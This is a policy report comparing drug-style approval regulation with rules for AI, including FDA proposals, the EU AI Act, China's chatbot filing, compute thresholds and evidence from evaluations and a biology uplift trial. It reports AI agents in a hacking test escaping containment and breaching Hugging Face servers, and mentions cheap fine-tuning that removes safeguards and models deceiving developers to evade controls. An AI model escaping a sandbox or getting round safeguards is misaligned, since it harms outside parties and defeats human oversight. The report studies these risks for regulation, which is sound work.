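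The FDA's main idea for testing comes from the way doctors qualify. Examiners test medical students on a sample of knowledge and reasoning, not every possible case, and new doctors then practise under supervision. For software, benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behaviour would serve as the exam, and what the FDA calls clinical confirmation would serve as the supervised practice. The company might run the software on past patients' records, or on live cases in a hospital without anyone acting on its answers. For riskier products, it might need a prospective clinical study. In each case the company would test the finished product that users see, not just the general model inside it.

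The comparison with doctors is weak because exam scores are a less reliable guide to how AI models will perform. A person who can answer hard questions about pneumonia can almost always answer easy ones too, but a model with an excellent exam score may still fail on a simple question with unusual wording. The clinical confirmation stage would catch some of these failures, so regulators probably need to rely on it more than medicine relies on supervised practice for doctors. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names, and that the FDA has skipped the prior question of how a maker should decide what counts as good enough.

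The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. It may be less reluctant now, since a pilot called TEMPO lets makers of digital devices for chronic disease ask the FDA not to enforce the premarket authorisation requirement while they collect data from real use. Kim objects to the whole trend because the FDA has a poor record of acting on problems after sale. Drug companies have been slow to finish the studies they promised at approval, which is a reason to take that objection seriously.

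Another difficulty is that many of these products will run on someone else's general model. If the developer updates the model, a medical product built on it may change without its maker doing anything. The FDA wants to know how makers would notice such changes. It also suggests a voluntary "master file" of confidential information about a model. The developer would give the file to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications. This would bring frontier developers who chose to take part into contact with a product regulator.

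None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's web page on the paper, leaves open whether the FDA even has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for premarket testing fit existing procedures but the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Much depends on how literally the FDA takes the comparison with doctors. If competency assessment is only a new way of organising test results, Lenz is probably right, but a credential that needs repeated renewal would be harder to fit into a law built around one-off clearance.

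The paper drew more than 500 public comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a trade report. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but asks the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Guidance could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took several more years to issue the key guidance.

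Congress may act first. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of a PATIENT AI Act and took comments on it until 1 December 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft would divide AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, with closer scrutiny for riskier ones. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and create a way for makers to get paid for AI tools. The rolling reviews would go beyond change control plans, which help only with changes that a company can predict when it first applies.

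### AI that produces evidence about a drug

The FDA also deals with AI that is not itself submitted for approval, such as a model that a drug company might use to analyse trial data or check the quality of manufactured drugs. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance for AI used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance does not cover AI used to discover drugs.

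Under this guidance, the company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk, writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, records the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is good enough for that role. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Covington notes that the 2026 device paper uses two similar scales.

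One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are unlikely to have the reaction, so that they can go home after a dose while the others stay under observation for 24 hours. If the company relies on the model alone to decide who goes home, the risk is high and it needs strong evidence for the model. It would need less evidence for the same model if every participant stayed in hospital anyway. The FDA judges the model for a specific use, just as it approves a drug for a specific use.

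### One model, three products

Suppose a developer has a general model that is good at answering medical questions, and three companies sell access to it.

The first company sells it as a chatbot for writing, coding and everyday questions. The company makes no medical claims, so the chatbot is probably not a device, even if a million people a day ask it about their symptoms. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, FDA says that developers don't generally intend foundation models (models that can serve many purposes) to be used as devices.

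The second company adds a calm voice and a sleep diary and sells the model as an app for better rest and less stress. It can rely on the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software as long as it doesn't market the app for a disease, but advertising it as a treatment for insomnia or depression would make the app a medical device.

The third company sells the model as a tool patients can use to check whether a mole is likely to be cancer. This makes it a medical device. The FDA has never authorised a generative AI device, so the company may struggle to find a predicate and have to use De Novo or premarket approval.

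A user could upload the same photo to all three products and get the same answer, but only the third company would have had to show the FDA that the answer is reliable. The chatbot may well do the most harm, because it has the most users. Conversations also don't stay within the limits a company intended. Arnold & Porter give the example of a tool that starts with general information and becomes increasingly directive as the user keeps asking.

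There is still a good case for the rule. If the FDA regulated everything that people consult about their health, it would have to regulate search engines and encyclopaedias. The rule also puts the burden on the company that profits from the medical claim. That company knows who its users are and can test its product for the one purpose it has chosen.

The intended-use rule can't address the dangers that make people want approval for frontier models. No company sells a model for attacking power stations or designing viruses, so a regulator that starts from the intended use will never ask whether the model can do these things. Adding similar regulators for finance, transport or education wouldn't change that.

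### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI mainly by use. ChatGPT, which appeared the following year, did not clearly fit its categories. Legislators kept the original scheme and added separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The original scheme of the EU AI Act is product-safety law of the kind that already covers toys and lifts. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment before sale.

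For most uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. A company with a program for sorting job applications would go through much the same steps as a toy maker and also enter the program in an EU database. Outside bodies are involved mainly for products that already needed them and for some biometric systems. Critics object to relying so much on companies to check their own work. National authorities can inspect a system and order it off the market, but companies don't need their approval before selling it.

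The Act also contains something close to a change control plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The duties for general-purpose models apply whatever the model is for. A developer must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must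 protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission thus has both powers in Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, mandatory testing and a veto, but the veto can come after release, because a developer that has done its tests and notified the Commission doesn't have to wait for an answer. An order to withdraw an open-weight model after its release may achieve very little.

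The high-risk rules have been delayed because the technical standards that companies need for their assessments weren't ready. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's rules for models, which legislators added late, are now enforceable, but most of what the Commission designed first does not yet apply.

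### China's filing system

China built its rules for generative AI on its controls over online speech. Since 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has required security assessments from online services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. In 2022 it added a register of recommendation algorithms and required companies to file their details within ten working days of launching a service. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply both requirements to AI services offered to the public in mainland China that have such influence, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot.

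A company tests its own service and writes a security assessment. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there review the file and try out the service before passing the case to the national office, which decides whether the company can launch.

Under China's "filing" process, a company has to wait until the regulator acts. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to a limited group of users in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had agreed. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had completed filings for 346 services. China treats models and the products built on them separately, and a company that builds a product on a model that has already completed filing usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

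The tests are unusually specific. A national standards committee published them in February 2024, and they became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Reviewers must also check a sample of 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.

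Hundreds of services have completed China's process, which shows that a government can screen chatbots before release without halting the industry. But the screening mostly covers risks that aren't catastrophic. The committee lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of people's rights. The Interim Measures also leave out AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything.

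## What exactly would be approved

When the FDA approves a drug, it approves the dose, the other ingredients, the factory and the use on the label as well as the molecule. Approving the molecule alone would not have made Massengill's elixir safe, because sulfanilamide was a useful drug and the solvent killed the patients. Still, a drug company knows what it has to submit, and every patient takes the same pill. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this sameness lets a regulator pool its data. The FDA can add up reports of liver damage from thousands of people because they all took the same drug. An AI regulator that receives a report about one model has to work out which other models the report applies to.

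### Five candidates

A law could require approval for a large training run before it starts. The developer already knows roughly how much computing power the run will need. But because there is no model to test yet, a regulator could examine only the developer's plans and security, not what the model will be able to do.

When the training run ends, the model is a set of weights that people can test. But developers tune a model before they release it, so the regulator would be approving a version that almost never reaches the public.

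A version is one exact file of weights, the closest thing in AI to a drug's molecule. A computer can calculate a short code from the file, called a hash, that changes if even one number in the file does. Anyone with access to the file could therefore check that the version on sale is the one the regulator approved. But the hash shows only that the file has changed. It would change if a developer retrained the model to resist a newly discovered trick for getting past its refusals, and also if a criminal retrained it to stop refusing.

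How dangerous a model is depends on more than its weights. In a chat window, a model can at most describe how to attack a computer network. The same weights may be able to carry out the attack if someone connects them to software, called scaffolding, that runs the model's commands and lets it work for hours. A regulator could approve the model together with its tools and filters, much as the FDA approves a drug together with its solvent. But deployers and users add their own tools after release, and the developer can't list them all in advance.

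An application, such as the mole checker in the previous section, is the closest match for a drug with a stated use, and product law already works this way. But thousands of applications may share one model, so the regulator would keep finding the same flaw in different applications. Approving applications would also miss misuse such as cyberattacks, because nobody would submit it for approval.

If a model needs approval before release, the most workable thing to approve is probably a version with stated safeguards, which the developer has tested with the best tools that anyone is likely to give it. A deployer who adds weaker tools then stays within what the regulator has examined. This does not address harm before release, when the regulator can act only on the training run and the developer's own use of the model.

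### Where laws and bills draw the line

Most rules identify frontier models by how much computation was used to train them. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but developers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess doesn't count, however much computing it took. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've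 developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be.

The stricter EU rules start at 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to them, and a developer above it can argue that they should not apply because its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones.

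California has tried two definitions. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered models made by spending more than $10 million to fine-tune one of these. The state passed SB 53 the following year. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts later tuning towards it (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue from all sources in the previous year.

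The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, sets both tests in dollars. The computing power behind the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the technology to others. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

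In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, applied only to companies that have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft federal bill.

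| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, or over $10 million of fine-tuning on such a model | None | Any company with a big enough model, even one with no revenue | Developers of cheaper models |
| **SB 53** | Over 10²⁶ operations, including tuning | Over $500 million in revenue of any kind, for the full duties | Rich companies, even if they earn little from AI | Start-ups, which have only light duties |
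| **EU AI Act**, stricter rules | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None | Most frontier developers, including those that publish weights | Developers of research models that stay in-house |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | Over $100 million of computing | $500 million from the technology, and sales to others | Big sellers, including deployers that trained nothing | Laboratories with no sales |
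| **Anthropic's framework** (proposal) | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Big laboratories, even before they sell anything | Small firms with efficient models |

On a literal reading of its revenue test, the Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply until 2028 to a newcomer whose first model comes out in March 2027, because the company earned nothing from the model in 2026. The Homeland Security secretary, who must update the bill's definitions every year, could close this gap. As it stands, the bill also doesn't cover open-weight models, according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

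A rough calculation allows the dollar and computing thresholds to be compared. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $139 million. At that price, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold buys 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If rents halve, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold.

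Better training methods weaken both kinds of line because they let developers get the same ability from less computing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research. The model's published size implies that the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, but it falls below every numerical line in the table.

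Anthropic concedes the point and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained and tested, whereas a developer can check its computing budget in advance. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must run the tests, but a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. The thresholds for company size are meant to spare small firms the paperwork, and their levels are fairly arbitrary. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the revenue figure in an earlier Anthropic proposal as about $100 million, a fifth of the current one.

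### One approved model and four changes

Suppose a regulator has approved a model called Alder, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, for use in a chat window with the developer's filters. In testing, Alder solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks and refused 99% of a set of dangerous requests. (All of these figures are invented.)

The law could treat later changes in one of three ways. Under a strict rule, any change to the weights, tools, safeguards or supplier needs a new approval. Under a "substantial change" rule, a change needs one only if it materially raises dangerous abilities or weakens safeguards. The third approach borrows the predetermined change control plan from medical device regulation. Under Alder's plan, the developer may retrain the model with up to 1% of the original computing power if the new version solves no more than 35 of the hacking tasks and refuses at least 98% of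 the dangerous requests.

The developer first fine-tunes Alder on legal documents. The new version solves 31 of the tasks and still refuses 99% of the requests.

Next, the developer gives Alder a web browser and software for running code, and lets it work on each task for several hours. It now solves 55 of the tasks, although its weights haven't changed.

The developer then distils Alder, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on Alder's answers. Training the small model took 10²⁴ operations, and it solves only 24 of the tasks. But it has retained Alder's knowledge better than Alder's tendency to refuse, and it refuses only 90% of the dangerous requests.

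Finally, another firm obtains the weights of the small model, runs them on its own servers with weaker filters, and sells the result under its own name.

| Change | Strict rule | "Substantial change" rule | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning on legal documents** | New approval | None needed | None needed, since the version passes the plan's tests |
| **New tools** | New approval | New approval | New approval, since the plan doesn't cover tools |
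| **Distillation** | New approval | New approval, because of the weaker refusals | New approval, since the plan covers only retraining |
| **Sale by another firm** | New approval | New approval, because of the weaker filters | New approval, since the plan binds only the developer |

The strict rule is the easiest to enforce, and a version of it works for generic drugs, whose makers need their own approval to sell a copy. For AI, it would often make safety worse. A developer that found a way around its model's refusals couldn't release a fix until the regulator had reviewed it. If the developer updated the model every month and each review took a month, it would always have an application pending.

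A "substantial change" rule avoids this, but somebody has to decide what is substantial. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides when a model qualifies. Anthropic would require a new report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a listed area of risk, or when the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards. An early version of SB 1047 was broader. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists several kinds of modification, including fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

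Under the EU's rules, a firm that modifies someone else's model instead becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For Alder, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, costing about $17 million at the prices above. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

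The one-third test has little to do with danger. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The test also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that whatever a developer builds on its own large training run stays part of the same model's life. The developer's duties continue throughout that life. But the same rule would leave a serious gap in an approval regime, because a developer could get consent for a mild version and then release a much stronger one.

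Distillation can produce a model that falls outside the regime entirely. Alder's small offshoot is below every computing threshold in the earlier table, so if the law measures each model separately, the regulator might never check whether it had changed. The law would have to cover models trained mainly on a covered model's answers. Small changes can also add up. If each new version may solve four more hacking tasks than the last, ten versions take Alder from 30 tasks to 70, so each new version should always be compared with the one the regulator examined.

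A frontier developer could probably write a change control plan for routine retraining. The plan only needs to measure the dangers that the regulator cares about, so it could work even though Alder has countless uses and the brain-scan program in the previous section had one job and one score. Anthropic lists four such dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The plan can't cover changes whose effects the developer can't predict, such as a new training method or tools that let the model work alone for much longer. It is also only as good as its tests, and a developer that keeps retraining against the same 100 tasks will learn to pass them without necessarily making the model safer.

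### Harm before release

A drug that fails its trials poses little danger if it goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with a failed AI model, which is a file that somebody can steal and use. A rival with enough access may not need the file, since it can distil a copy from the model's answers. Staff also use new models before release, and testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself do damage.

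In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals and switched off filters (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

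An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool then raised an alarm on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

The agents ran on several OpenAI models. The most capable was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so a requirement for approval before release would not have applied to it. Approval regulation would also lead developers to run more tests like this one. Drug law deals with the same problem by requiring an investigational new drug application (IND) before the first human trial, because a trial can hurt people too.

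Current AI rules barely cover this stage. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Some internal use counts as putting a model on the market, for example if the use is essential to a service the company sells, but a prototype in a hacking test would hardly qualify. The Next Web therefore doubts that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applied to the prototype. The Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, covers only technology a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover the breach that prompted it.

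SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But they have to report an incident mainly when someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test counts as a test of that kind.

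Carpenter and Ezell say a regulator could require approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for running the data centres where developers train and store regulated models. Before training, the regulator has no model to test, but it can judge whether the developer's security would prevent the model from being stolen and whether its test environment would contain a capable agent.

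### Regulating uses instead

Many critics would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. The same model can be harmless in a homework app and dangerous in the control room of a power station. The station's operator and the agency that already supervises it know what could go wrong there. A rule on the model also burdens every harmless use. Newsom made part of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He also objected that a bill aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The second objection is sound, but it supports measuring capabilities better rather than regulating uses, because a rule on uses could also miss a dangerous small model.

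Rules on uses also put the duty on companies that may be unable to carry it out. Carpenter and Ezell note that deployers often lack the expertise and money to test a model thoroughly, and especially the inside information that its developer doesn't share. A hospital software firm can check whether a model summarises patient records correctly, but it can't easily find out whether the developer trained the model in a way that made it deceptive. There are also far fewer developers than deployers, so checking for a dangerous ability once, at the developer, takes less work than checking thousands of products.

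The Hugging Face breach is harder still for a use-based regime to handle, since the prototype had no customers and no use beyond research.

Rules on uses are still needed. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will miss melanomas on dark skin in one company's app, or rank women lower in another company's hiring tool. Someone has to test the finished products, and the companies deploying them are in the best position to do it.

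## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough

If the law requires approval for each version of a model together with its safeguards, the developer has to send the regulator evidence. Most of the evidence developers have today comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might ask a model 300 questions about virology, or give it 100 hacking tasks, and report a score. A regulator can conclude much less from that score than the FDA can from the results of the blood pressure pill's Phase 3 trial.

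### A Phase 3 trial and a model evaluation

A drug company tests a blood pressure pill on people who resemble the patients who will later take it, so the FDA can apply the results to patients outside the trial. An AI evaluation usually consists of questions that somebody wrote, and it is hard to say how well they represent what users will type. The FDA's idea of examining medical software like a new doctor has the same weakness. If the worry is misuse, the relevant population is people who want to do serious harm, and researchers can't recruit them.

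A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. For a blood pressure pill, this is the fall in blood pressure, which the FDA accepts as a substitute for counting strokes because many earlier trials showed that lowering blood pressure prevents them. A model's score on virology questions is likewise a substitute for the outcome that matters, whether somebody makes a weapon, but no comparable research connects the two. Some scores also don't reflect safeguards. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks on which leading models match or beat human experts, excludes a model's refusals from its results. That makes sense for measuring ability, but a regulator would need a second test to find out whether the safeguards work.

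In a drug trial, a control group takes a placebo or an older drug. ABC-Bench compares models with a small group of experts, which shows how skilled a model is but not how much it adds to what people can do without it. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, and decide what the second group may use instead. Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, compared the plans that novices made for reconstructing a dangerous virus with Beam and with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and was not statistically significant. If every developer uses the last model released as the control, the danger can rise a little with each release without any single trial showing a large increase.

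Drug companies pre-register their trials by writing down the endpoint and the analysis before they start, so they can't search the data for a favorable result. An AI developer can run an evaluation many times and publish the run it prefers. Evaluators should still try many prompts and tools, because someone who wants to misuse a model will do the same. But the developer has an incentive to stop early, since a less thorough search for dangerous abilities makes its model seem safer. A regulator would therefore want to agree in advance on how much effort goes into the search.

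Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Drug companies usually aim for 80% or 90%. An AI developer can often increase power cheaply by adding questions to a benchmark, but if the trial needs human participants, increasing power is as expensive as it is in medicine.

Drug companies have to give the FDA their data, but AI developers mostly decide what to show. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on AI capabilities. Developers would measure those capabilities partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published such scores for its own models, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that they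 come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### Risks without probabilities

Better trials would solve only part of the problem. The FDA can often roughly estimate the probability of a drug's harms, such as liver damage, from the record of earlier drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a subfield of medicine studies what cancer drugs do to the heart.

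They contrast this with a kind of uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. One example is a terrorist group using a model to make a virus. This has no track record from which to estimate a rate, and a record from older models would be of little use for estimating the risk from a more capable one.

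With AI, the list of dangers to test for may itself be incomplete. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, because the testers mostly study scenarios they have already imagined. They also cite Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

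Many AI harms also depend on people who adapt. An attacker can read about a model's safeguards, try thousands of ways around them and use the one that works. Medicine faces a somewhat similar problem when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but bacteria don't plan, and doctors can track resistance as it spreads.

Some AI risks can be measured by sampling. A hospital, for example, can check a random sample of a chatbot's answers to estimate how often it gets a dose wrong. Evidence of safety is hardest to get for rare, severe and deliberate harms, which are the main reason for proposing that frontier models require approval.

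### What a clean test record proves

Even when testers can measure a risk, they need an enormous number of tests to rule out rare failures. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

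The last column of the table assumes a billion uses a day, which the most popular chatbot already exceeds.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Most uses are harmless, so the regulator should count only the ones that could lead to disaster. If a model is used a billion times a day and one use in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there are 1,000 such attempts a day. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 of them helps about one would-be attacker a day. Running 3,000 tests is much more informative if they include only dangerous requests, but it still can't rule out harm on this scale.

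The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are independent. In a drug trial they nearly are, because one patient's reaction to the drug has little effect on another's. But a developer may produce its 3,000 tests by writing 30 dangerous requests in 100 wordings each. If the wording doesn't affect the model's response, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10. The tests also provide no evidence about kinds of request they don't include.

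Failures after release aren't independent either, because every copy of a version has the same weaknesses and the first person to find a way past the refusals can post it online. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean 99 days with none and 100,000 on the hundredth, so a regulator that watched only the first 99 days could wrongly conclude that the model never fails.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

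*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a clinical trial of a catastrophic AI risk. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant lab work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless versions of the materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

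The trial followed drug-trial practice closely. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the statistical plan drew on international guidance for drug trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

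The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group.

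The rest of the data suggests that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

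Tests on computers give a different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, a long-form virology test. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the rise in accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

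A regulator could conclude from the Hong trial that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, and probably did not raise success at a typical task by more than a factor of about 2.6. The trial does not rule out a smaller benefit to beginners or a greater benefit to trained biologists.

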